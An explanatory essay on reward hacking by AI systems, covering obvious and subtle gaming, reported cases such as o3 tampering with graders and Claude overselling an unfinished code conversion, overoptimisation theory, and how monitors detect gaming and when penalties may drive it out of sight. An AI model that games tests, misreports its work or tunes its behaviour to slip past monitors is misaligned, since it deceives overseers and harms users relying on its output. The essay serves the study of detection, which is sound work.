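# Obvious and subtle gaming of objectives by AI systems, and what detection can catch

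## What makes gaming obvious or subtle

Developers train most modern AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, some procedure scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is usually a proxy for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the usual proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed unit tests (small automatic checks of a piece of code) for working software. A system can raise its score by doing the task well, but it can sometimes also do so by means that do not serve the task. Researchers mostly call this second kind of behaviour, gaming, "reward hacking" or "specification gaming".

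Gaming is obvious when a competent checker can quickly recognise it from the record of what the system did, as when a coding system overwrites the test its code had to pass. Subtle gaming looks like good or ordinary work unless the checker has expertise, time or a better measure than the proxy.

### Proxies, graders and monitors

Developers accept proxies because the real goal is often impossible to score directly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes from machine-learning researchers, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by bringing an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Developers therefore usually train agents on the in-game score, which also rewards killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021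 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters there. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The grader is whatever assigns the score. It may be a set of tests, a person, an AI model acting as judge, or a reward model, which developers train to predict what people would prefer. Graders also matter after training, because companies and outside evaluators run finished models on tasks and score the results automatically. A monitor is a separate check, usually another AI model, that reads the record of an attempt (the commands, the edited files, the final message) and flags suspected gaming. For many current models, the record includes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts or answers. If developers deduct points whenever the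 monitor flags an attempt, the monitor becomes part of the grader, and a system can learn to game it too.

Researchers knew the problem from games and simulated robots before language models made it urgent. In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) reported collecting about 60 cases. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. A simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A boat in the racing game CoastRunners earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled and hit the same ones repeatedly. In Dharna and colleagues' retelling, the boat kept catching fire and ramming other boats, but still averaged about 20 percent more points than human players.

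Anyone who watches that boat for a minute can see that something has gone wrong. Another case in the collection was harder to spot. People watched clips of a robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the graders until the researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

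Krakovna and colleagues also acknowledged that a bizarre solution may be exactly what the designer hoped for, a difficulty that remains. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move against Lee Sedol, some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move proved pivotal to the game. The flipped block and AlphaGo's move lie on one spectrum, and Krakovna and colleagues had no objective way to separate them.

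### The quarrel over "reward hacking"

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as meeting the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Many researchers call the same thing "reward hacking". *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on an evaluation function and developers or users did not intend it. The paper notes that "reward hacking" sometimes means only the exploitation of rewards during training, and sometimes any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a finished model.

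There is a decent argument for using "reward hacking" narrowly. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, caught OpenAI's o3 tampering with timers and graders in 2025, the model was earning no reward for its scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* acknowledges this in a footnote and treats the behaviour as evidence of a habit from training. An online essay, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, replies that training on a flawed reward is only one possible source of the habit. It separates "misspecified-reward exploitation", where training reinforces behaviour the developers did not want to reward, from "task gaming", where a model cheats on a task it was given in words.

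Exploiting a training reward and cheating on a task often coincide, but either can occur alone. Rogero recounts that several versions of ChatGPT developed a fixation on goblins because a reward model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" persona gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Those models exploited a training reward without cheating on any task. The essay also cites experiments in which models learned to cheat on tasks even though every label in their training was correct. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a developer who assumes that every cheating model had a faulty training reward will focus on repairing training environments and may miss the cause.

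The essay would reserve "reward hacking" for the training case, but the broad usage persists. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt it in *RH-Detect*, a benchmark for monitors. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, avoid the dispute by using the term "evaluation cheating". They divide it into solution contamination, where a model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring. "Gaming" covers both the training case and the finished model, and does not imply that the system meant to cheat.

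### One task, four ways to a perfect score

Suppose a developer asks four coding systems to speed up a slow program that looks up customer records. The grader runs each new program on 100 test inputs. An input counts as a success if the output is correct and the timer shows at least a fivefold speed-up, and the score is the percentage of successes. All four systems score 100.

- Version (a) disables the timer, so that every run appears to take no time. The program is as slow as before.
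- Version (b) stores the correct answers to the 100 test inputs and returns them on request. Any other input goes to the old, slow code.
- Version (c) makes ordinary look-ups much faster. It also removes the code that handles records with missing dates, which make up 5 percent of real use and do not occur in the tests. Its closing message reports that the job is finished.
- Version (d) gives the same wrong results on records with missing dates, because the system mistakenly believed that its faster method worked for them.

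Version (d) is an honest failure: work that falls short through error, with no manipulation of the score.

Real systems have produced behaviour similar to the first three. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write fast code for graphics chips, reports that some agents bypassed the timing mechanism and others exploited the way its timing loop repeats the same work. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, describe similar behaviour on GSO, their benchmark for speeding up real software libraries. A Gemini model made one library faster by deleting the step that registers each newly created data model. Shetty and Jain explain that the tests passed because none of them checked whether a user could still save such a data model to a file.

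Another case from Shetty and Jain is harder to classify. GPT-5 had to speed up the exponential function in NumPy, a numerical library, and made it look up results in a stored table of 65,536 values. The table is complete, because it serves a 16-bit number format that has only 65,536 possible values, and programmers use such tables all the time, even though the method sounds like version (b). Shetty and Jain object that the patch speeds up only the narrow path that some tests exercise.

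In the other case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed a quick way to tell whether a list of row numbers was an unbroken run. The human expert's solution checks the whole list once, when the dataset is created. Claude's code checks only the first, middle and last entries, so it treats the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 as unbroken and returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Shetty and Jain class this as a hack. But a tired programmer could have written the same lines in good faith, and the code alone doesn't show whether it belongs with version (c) or version (d).

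### Four marks of obviousness

People may call gaming obvious because of a suspicious action in the record, a stated intention to cheat, a large score gap, or how little expertise a checker needs to see the problem. The score gap is the difference between the measured score and a better measure of real success. For the look-up program, a better measure would be the same percentage computed on fresh inputs from real use. In a typical run, the four versions might look like this.

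| Version | Suspicious action | Stated intention | Score gap | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Timer disabled | An edit to the timing code | A comment such as "skip timing" | 100 − 0 = 100 | Little |
| (b) Stored answers | A table of test answers | Reasoning about which inputs the tests use | 100 − 0 = 100 | Little |
| (c) Hard cases dropped | A deletion that could pass for tidying up | None | 100 − 95 = 5 | Knowledge of the program and its users |
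| (d) Honest mistake | None | None | 100 − 95 = 5 | The same as for (c) |

The marks cluster here, which is why a single word like "obvious" seems to do. They need not.

Take the gap first. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built a benchmark around it. Coding agents see tests that exercise each feature of a program separately, and hidden tests then combine the same features as a user would. The gap is

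Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

When asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's Codex agent produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to precomputed outputs. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table over the compiler because it scored higher.

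That 97-point gap involved a blatant trick, but agents on a database task produced a 65-point gap without one. They wrote separate code for each type of query, and each piece passed its own test but failed when a query needed several pieces together. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate, and they found it far more common than outright exploits. Yet they count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad a use of the term. When they let agents see combined tests in advance, the gap barely changed on several tasks, and they suspect that those tasks were just hard. Some of what they measure is honest failure, so a large gap shows that the score is wrong but doesn't establish the reason.

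A small gap doesn't rule out gaming either. The dropped records in version (c) produce a gap of 5 points, which a developer could easily attribute to noise, and the gap would be zero if the fresh inputs happened to contain no missing dates.

Suspicious actions can also occur when there is no gap to exploit. On one of METR's programming tasks, agents often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere they could access and wrote code to read them, but there were no stored answers. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking, though it acknowledged that it was unclear whether they were really cheating.

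Conversely, an agent can defeat a timer without doing anything that looks like tampering. In one *SOL-ExecBench* case, the agent's code failed to pass along a setting that controls which queue of work the graphics chip records. The program did its calculation once, passed the correctness check, and then computed nothing during the timed repetitions. The effect is the same as in version (a), but the cause is a missing detail in technical code, which a specialist might catch and might well take for a bug.

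A stated intention is the most convenient sign of gaming, when there is one. METR found that o3 described its exploits openly, in its output and in the chain-of-thought samples that METR reviewed. But a model can also take a shortcut while its chain of thought presents a plausible solution that conceals the exploit, which *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) calls "implicit reward hacking". Sometimes there may be no intention to find. METR left one task out of its reward-hacking results because models kept using operations that the instructions had forbidden, and it was unclear whether this was a learned strategy or the models had lost track of the instructions.

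In METR's experience, even when tasks are scored automatically, a reviewer often needs specific domain knowledge to tell a clever optimisation from a brittle hack. As with AlphaGo's move, strange code with a very high score might be either.

How much the difference between versions (c) and (d) matters depends on what the checker wants to know. For measurement, NIST, the US standards institute that houses Hamin and Edelman's centre, judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended. By that standard, both scores of 100 are wrong by the same 5 points and for the same reason. Someone predicting how the system will behave on the next job needs to tell the two versions apart. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, offers a workable rule that errors and incomplete work count as reward hacking only if the model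 uses them to influence the evaluation. Under that rule, the closing message in version (c), which reports a finished job, matters as much as the deletion.

### Subtle by nature, or hidden on purpose

Much subtle gaming involves no concealment. A model that learns from people's ratings may learn to flatter, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. The flattering answer is itself the gaming, so there is no other act for a monitor to find. Padding works the same way. Quan and colleagues give the example of a model that fills a recommendation letter with superlatives instead of evidence, when the letter's score depends partly on how many positive words it contains. The database code that passed only narrow tests is another example of gaming without concealment.

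Some gaming can't be detected from any single record, even by a perfect reader. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues set up a customer-service task in which the model must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model that games its ratings will leave out the link more often when the customer is angry. Because a single missing link could be an accident, they measure gaming by taking the share of angry conversations without one and subtracting the share of friendly conversations without one.

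Deliberate hiding adds a step that serves only to mislead the checker. Quan and colleagues describe an agent that plays the word-guessing game Wordle, reads the answer from a file, and then makes up plausible guesses. The cheating is hard to detect from the guesses alone, but a reviewer who sees the file access needs no expertise to recognize it. A fuller record exposes this kind of gaming, but it helps much less with flattery or padding, where everything was already visible and the checker lacked a good enough standard to judge it.

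Overselling, which means reporting work as more complete, certain or successful than it is, falls between obvious and subtle gaming. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a request to Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a codebase to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its summary, the model described the result as an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When the user asked directly whether it had done the conversion, the model said it had not.

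This is an example of version (c) from real use. The essay's author guesses that such behaviour comes more from learned habits than from any plan to deceive, and grants that some of it may be innocent error. These are one heavy user's impressions, mostly from unusually difficult tasks, so they illustrate the type but are little evidence of how common it is.

Whether gaming is subtle depends on who is checking and with what. The robot hand's trick was hard to spot from the one camera angle people had, but would have been obvious from the side. Dharna and colleagues describe an image system that had to turn aerial photographs into simple maps and then rebuild the photographs from the maps. It hid the fine detail of each photograph in the map as a faint pattern, so a patch of map that looked solid grey came back as a white roof with black dots in the right places. People can't see the pattern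 by looking at the map, but they can tell something is hidden there by comparing the map with the rebuilt photograph. Likewise, a clerk who handles records with missing dates every day would catch version (c) within minutes of using it, but an outside reviewer who has only the test results never would.

### How to count what a monitor catches

Suppose a monitor reads ten records and gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Four contain gaming. A disabled timer gets 95, a table of stored answers gets 90, and two cases of quietly dropped inputs get 40 and 20. The other six are clean. One of these, an honest mistake like version (d), gets 50, and the rest get 30, 15, 10, 5 and 2.

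Someone must then choose a threshold above which the monitor flags a case. The detection rate is the share of gaming cases that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases that it flags.

| Threshold | Gaming flagged | Clean flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% |
| 35 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% |
| 18 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 100% | 33% |

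Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare monitors without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a monitor ranks a random gaming case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, four gaming cases and six clean ones make 24 pairs. If the monitor ranks the gaming case higher in 21 of them, its AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875.

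That figure combines obvious and subtle cases. The monitor gets all 12 pairs right on the two obvious cases, an AUROC of 1, but only 9 of 12 on the two subtle ones, an AUROC of 0.75. With eight obvious cases and the same two subtle ones, the overall figure would have risen to 0.95 with no improvement in the monitor. Quan and colleagues warn of a related distortion when researchers pool cases from different datasets, so they also report an average over the separate datasets.

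The monitor's measured accuracy also depends on the labels. If whoever labelled the records had confused the honest mistake scored at 50 with the dropped inputs scored at 40, the monitor would have appeared more accurate, ordering 22 of the 24 pairs correctly.

When gaming is rarer, a larger share of flags are false alarms. At the threshold of 35, a batch of 10,000 records with 100 gaming cases would yield 75 correct flags and 1,650 false ones, so about one flag in 23 would be correct. METR's two methods for finding reward hacking in o3's runs both had very high false-alarm rates, and METR used them only to pick out runs for people to read.

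## Theory: why obvious gaming is easier to catch, and what happens to the rest

Developers would not need monitors if they could write a proxy that no system can game. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that such a proxy almost never exists. Its results concern policies, which are rules that set the probability of each action in each situation. Training moves a system from one policy to another, usually one with a higher proxy score.

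### When a system can game a proxy

A proxy and a true reward are "hackable", in their definition, if some pair of policies π and π′ comes out in opposite orders. With J for the average reward a policy earns:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A system that moves from π to π′ raises its score and does worse work.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers the latter. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders, so leaving out the kitchen does no harm.

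That only holds while the robot does the same thing every day. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another cleans the attic and the kitchen nine days in ten and cleans nothing on the tenth. The first averages 1 on the two-room proxy and the second averages 0.9, but the owner gets an average of 1 clean room a day from the first and 1.8 from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Once a system can mix its actions in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. For systems that can remember what they have done, the proof is short. Suppose a proxy is unhackable, and the system tosses a weighted coin at the start to choose between the best and the worst policy. For any other policy, some weight α gives this mixture the same true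 reward as that policy, and some weight β gives it the same proxy reward. If α and β differed, a weight halfway between them would make the mixture beat that policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α and β must be equal for every policy, which means the two rewards rank all policies alike.

The negative result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only nearly deterministic ones. A useful unhackable proxy always exists when the list of policies is finite. But a language model picks its words according to probabilities that training adjusts continuously, so the negative result seems to fit it better, even though the proof covers only finite environments.

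Skalse and colleagues admit that the definition is very strict, and that hackability is therefore "far from a guarantee of hacking". It counts a pair of policies even if their true rewards differ only very slightly, and even if training would never produce either policy. It also counts harmless pairs, in which some complicated behaviour has a low proxy score and a high true reward. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes might solve climate change instead, though they note that this is unlikely.

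*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below what the base policy earned. This definition makes it possible to prove that some proxies are not hackable, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does for its repaired proxies. But the definition also excludes much subtle gaming. The look-up program that got faster by dropping records with missing dates would not count if its owner still preferred it, on balance, to the old slow one.

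### How proxy and true reward come apart

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tracks both rewards as a language model is optimised, to see how the damage develops in practice. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies, then optimised models from the GPT-3 series against these proxies. They did this with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

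Under both methods the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues express the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a model's outputs have moved from where they started. The gold score R then follows

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and its training data. In the first formula the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it began at twice that distance. In the second it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back at the start about 2.7 times as far out. A developer who sees only the proxy score gets no sign of having passed the peak. The best-of-n formula also survived a real test: they settled on it using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

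Part of the shortfall involves no bad behaviour. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus a random error, and the two vary equally and independently. An answer that scores 2 points above average then has an expected quality only 1 point above average, because picking the top scorer selects for lucky errors as much as for quality. No individual answer can be identified as gaming the proxy. This effect alone would slow the rise of the gold score but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers tended to win still gives higher scores to longer answers when the extra length no longer helps.

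These measurements come from small models in 2022, and the formulas may not carry over to current systems. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves could break down once models could actively manipulate a proxy, which theirs could not do. o3 did this in 2025 when it tampered with graders. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that performance also depends on the amount of training data, growing roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation does not improve performance, and to benefit from doubling K, a developer must roughly square the number of comparisons.

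Gao's curves bend smoothly, but Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found some sudden drops in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. As they gave the agents larger neural networks, the true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those five, it fell abruptly, at a network size where the agent switched to a different strategy.

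In one traffic task the goal was short journeys and the proxy was average speed. Agents with small neural networks let the cars they controlled merge onto the highway, but those with larger networks parked them on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everybody slows to 90 km/h, the average speed is 90. If it stays on the ramp, the others drive at 100 and the average is 95, even though the waiting car never finishes its journey.

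Anyone who looked at the ramp would see the problem at once, but someone with only the average speed would see an improvement, and extrapolating from the smaller networks would have given no warning. Checking that proxy and true reward usually move together is not enough either. They were positively correlated in most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, and gaming occurred anyway. The parked cars were an exception, with a negative correlation.

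Pan and colleagues expected gaming to become more pronounced as systems grew more powerful. Four years later, Rogero describes the evidence as mixed. More capable models game in more sophisticated ways, but benchmarks give conflicting results on whether they do it more often.

### What a monitor misses

Obvious gaming leaves something in the record that clean work almost never contains, such as an edit to the file with the tests. A monitor can flag every such edit and raise few false alarms. The traces of subtle gaming, such as a deleted branch of code or a confident summary, often appear in clean work too. A monitor that flagged them all would produce more flags than reviewers could check, so whoever sets the threshold has to let some subtle gaming through.

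Suppose a developer checks 10,000 runs, of which 150 contain obvious gaming and 50 contain subtle gaming. The monitor flags 98 percent of the obvious cases, 40 percent of the subtle ones and 3 percent of the clean runs. (These are made-up rates; measured ones vary a lot between monitors and datasets.)

| Kind of run | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious gaming | 150 | 147 | 3 |
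| Subtle gaming | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Clean | 9,800 | 294 | 9,506 |

Reviewers get 167 true flags and 294 false ones, so they must discard nearly two flags in three. The monitor catches 83.5 percent of the gaming overall. Subtle cases make up 25 percent of all the gaming, but they account for 30 of the 33 cases the monitor misses (about 91 percent) and only 12 percent of those it catches. A developer who treated the caught cases as a fair sample would therefore conclude that this system's gaming is nearly always obvious.

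Improving the monitor's detection of obvious gaming would catch at most three more cases. Reading unflagged records at random would eventually turn up some of the subtle cases, but only about one in 318 of those records contains subtle gaming, and the reader still has to recognise it.

Real developers don't know how many cases they have missed. They can roughly estimate the number by comparing two detection methods, as METR did on one set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI monitor found four cases of reward hacking. A search for abnormally high scores found three, two of which the monitor had also found. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. The high-score search found half of the monitor's cases. If it also found half of all cases, there were six in total, one more than the five METR knew about.

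With numbers this small, the estimate means little, and it is probably too low. Two methods that both favour blatant cases will find many of the same ones, and cases too subtle for either method don't affect the estimate. METR took the disagreement between its methods as a sign that it might be significantly underestimating reward hacking.

### Small effects need a lot of data

Some subtle gaming appears only in averages, like the missing rating links in the customer-service task. The usual formula for the number of conversations needed in each group, angry and friendly, is

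n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

Here δ is the gap to be detected and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. The 1.96 sets the risk of finding a gap when there is none at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of size δ. For a yes-or-no outcome σ is at most 0.5, and at that value the formula becomes n = 3.92/δ².

If the link is missing 20 percentage points more often for angry customers, about 98 conversations of each kind are enough to detect the difference. If the gap is 2 points, a tenth of the size, it takes about 9,800 of each, a hundred times as many.

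Setting σ to 0.5 gives the worst case, and a tester needs fewer inputs when an outcome is nearly certain. Telling a look-up program that succeeds on 95 percent of real inputs from one that succeeds on all of them takes roughly 150 inputs for each program, compared with almost 1,600 in the worst case. That is still far more than a reviewer reads closely. Gao and colleagues used a synthetic gold standard for a similar reason, because small effects and the many measurements they needed would have required too many human labels.

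The formula also requires a second measure that can be trusted. Missing links are easy to count. But if a model's research summaries have become more pleasing and less accurate, the only available judge may have the same weakness the model exploits. In that case, 9,800 verdicts per group would give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity, because averaging reduces random error but not bias.

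Even the gold model in Gao's experiment has this limitation. It stands in for what raters choose, and raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks like what they wanted. Pan and colleagues point out that in real traffic control or a real epidemic, the true reward may be observable only occasionally, or never.

### Whether penalties drive gaming out of sight

In its 2025 post on o3, METR argued that it was good the cheating was so blatant. The model described its exploits accurately, and the programs it wrote tended to fail in ways that people would notice. Developers therefore got an early sign of misalignment, and users were less likely to unknowingly rely on broken work.

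One possible remedy is to run a monitor during training and take away reward whenever it catches the model gaming. METR expected this to discourage gaming somewhat. But it would also favour any gaming that the monitor can't detect, and might teach the model to scheme against the monitor.

Suppose that, in the example of 10,000 runs, training against the monitor turns all 150 obvious cases into subtle ones. The monitor now catches 80 of the 200 gaming cases, down from 167, and misses 120, up from 33. If training had instead turned those 150 cases into honest work, confirmed cases would have fallen to 20. The developer sees a drop in confirmed cases either way, so METR advised people to look harder for subtle gaming if blatant gaming stopped appearing.

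Whether a penalty has this perverse effect depends on what each behaviour earns once the penalty is in place. Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, subtle gaming earns 0.9, and each flag subtracts 1. If the monitor wrongly flags 3 percent of honest work, honest work nets 0.6 − 0.03 = 0.57. Subtle gaming nets 0.9 minus its detection rate, so it comes out ahead of honest work only if the monitor catches it less than 33 percent of the time. The monitor in the example catches 40 percent, which lowers the net reward for subtle gaming to 0.5, below that for honest work, even though the monitor misses most of it.

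In general, let f be the false-alarm rate, P the penalty, q the detection rate for subtle gaming, and R_h and R_s the rewards for honest work and subtle gaming. Subtle gaming pays if R_s − qP > R_h − fP, which rearranges to

q < f + (R_s − R_h)/P.

A smaller penalty or a larger reward difference raises this threshold. The next table adds obvious gaming, which earns a perfect score of 1 and is detected 98 percent of the time, and shows each behaviour's net reward.

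| Penalty | Honest work | Subtle gaming | Obvious gaming | Subtle gaming beats honest work if caught less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.90 | always |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.10 | −0.96 | 18% |

With a penalty of 0.1, obvious gaming still earns the highest reward. At 0.5, obvious gaming is no longer worthwhile and subtle gaming earns the most, which is the outcome METR feared. At 1, honesty earns the most. With these figures, subtle gaming earns the most for any penalty between about 0.17 and 0.81.

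So a penalty may fail without leading the model to hide its gaming. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports training experiments in which light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop the model from learning the exploit, as in the table's first row.

A higher penalty P can make up for a lower detection rate, but it also makes false alarms more harmful. Rearranged again, the formula requires P to exceed (R_s − R_h)/(q − f). The required penalty is 0.82 at a detection rate of 40 percent, 4.3 at 10 percent and 15 at 5 percent. With a penalty of 15, one false alarm cancels the reward from 25 honest runs. Training would then push the system to avoid anything that looks odd to the monitor, including unusual good work like AlphaGo's 37th move. If the monitor flags subtle gaming no more often than honest work, no penalty is large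 enough.

METR's alternative was to use the monitor only to find exploits, and repair the scoring so those exploits stop working. In the formula, this lowers R_s and doesn't change P. If the repaired grader rewards subtle gaming no more than honest work, the threshold falls to f, and any monitor that does better than chance is sufficient. METR called this more robust and more difficult. It works well when the flaw is in a timer, but it's less clear what a developer would repair when the grader is a person who responds to flattery.

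### What the calculation leaves out

Training strengthens behaviour that the system happens to try, whereas the table assumes that the system compares all three behaviours and chooses the one with the highest reward. A high-reward form of subtle gaming does no harm if it never turns up in training. For much the same reason, Skalse and colleagues wanted later theory to weigh policies by how likely the search is to encounter them.

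The outcome can then depend on chance. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), one form of direct penalty kept gaming low in two training runs but failed in a third with a different random seed. A more capable system may also find strategies that a weaker one never reaches, as the larger traffic agents did.

The detection rate q isn't constant either. A system under training may drift towards variants of its behaviour that the monitor scores as innocent, and q then falls while the developer's estimate of it stays the same. Pan and colleagues anticipated this in 2022, noting that a detector built into the training objective needs to withstand an agent optimising against it.

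The reward calculation also omits how the lesson generalises, which is harder to account for. A system that has lost reward for overwriting tests may learn to do the task, to leave test files alone, or to overwrite them only where no monitor is looking. All three get the same reward on the penalised runs, so the calculation can't distinguish them. METR did not claim to know which is most likely, but thought that more training on following people's intentions, in more varied settings, might be enough. At the other extreme, a model might learn to keep all misaligned reasoning out of its chain of thought.

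Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers AI systems motivated to do well in training and evaluation. It predicts that their misbehaviour would be noticeable at first, because such a system cares about its score on the current task and has little reason to wait for a better opportunity or worry about what people discover later. It would also adapt quickly when developers changed what they reward. But it would put effort only into what somebody might check, and the essay compares the result to a Potemkin village, with an impressive front and little behind it. The essay acknowledges that this is speculative, but if it is right, penalties would easily change how these systems behave without doing much to change their motives.

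### An early version of the worry

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the larger problem in *What failure looks like* in 2019, before language models could do much of this. Trial and error is a powerful way to reach goals that people can measure quickly, but it is much less useful for goals they can't measure. Christiano contrasts persuading someone with helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime with preventing crime. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for ones that improve the measured result.

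Christiano expected people to cope for a while by noticing each failure, improving the proxy and adding restrictions. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for unaided human judgement, and people would have to find even the fixes by trial and error, guided by some other easily measured target. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. In the essay's second part, about systems that seek influence, he makes a point close to METR's, that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never get a medium-sized warning.

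In the discussion under the essay, Christiano also gave a reason to expect obvious gaming to be easier to deal with than subtle gaming. Most routes to something as drastic as corrupting a sensor pass through intermediate stages that contain hints of it. A weaker AI could recognise the hints and give those stages a low reward, so training would steer the system away before it got that far. Christiano thought this would stop working at some point, but quite late, and that people would most likely avoid catastrophe overall.

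Another researcher, Carl Shulman, doubted that a world of subtle failures without overt ones could last. Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would undo harms such as feeds that maximise clicks. That depends on how well the AI can help with alignment. Redwood Research expects problems there, because developers can check work on AI capabilities by running experiments and watching benchmark scores, while much safety work has no comparable test.

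## Tests of monitors on labelled examples

To measure how much gaming a monitor catches, researchers collect records of AI systems at work and label each one as gaming or clean. The monitor gives every record a suspicion score without seeing the labels. Researchers then compare the scores with the labels to calculate the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUROC.

The hardest part of these tests is collecting enough examples of spontaneous gaming. As a result, many datasets consist largely of gaming by models that researchers told to cheat. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks, of which METR labelled only 103 as spontaneous reward hacking.

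### What a pooled score hides

Quan and colleagues built the benchmark RH-Detect by merging eleven public datasets into one format. They tested monitors on six of these datasets, which supplied 5,021 cases. Each case is a task and one attempt at it, ranging from a short answer to a long record of an agent using tools. The monitors were six fairly cheap off-the-shelf models. Each one read a case without seeing which dataset it came from and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it contained gaming.

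The best monitor, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached an AUROC of 0.962, followed by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with 0.960. With the threshold at 50, Qwen wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of the clean cases and Gemini 2.2 percent. GPT-5 Nano reached an AUROC of 0.817 and flagged 35 percent of the clean cases.

The results look less uniform when broken down by type of gaming. The next table gives the range of accuracy for four of the stronger monitors: Qwen, Gemini and two Llama 4 models. (A sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, became unavailable before it had scored every dataset.)

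| Type of gaming | Example | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tampering | Replacing the check that decides the score | 334 | 98–100% |
| Style gaming | Padding a letter with superlatives | 2,261 | 91–95% |
| Deception | Reading the answer, then faking the guesses | 407 | 90–92% |
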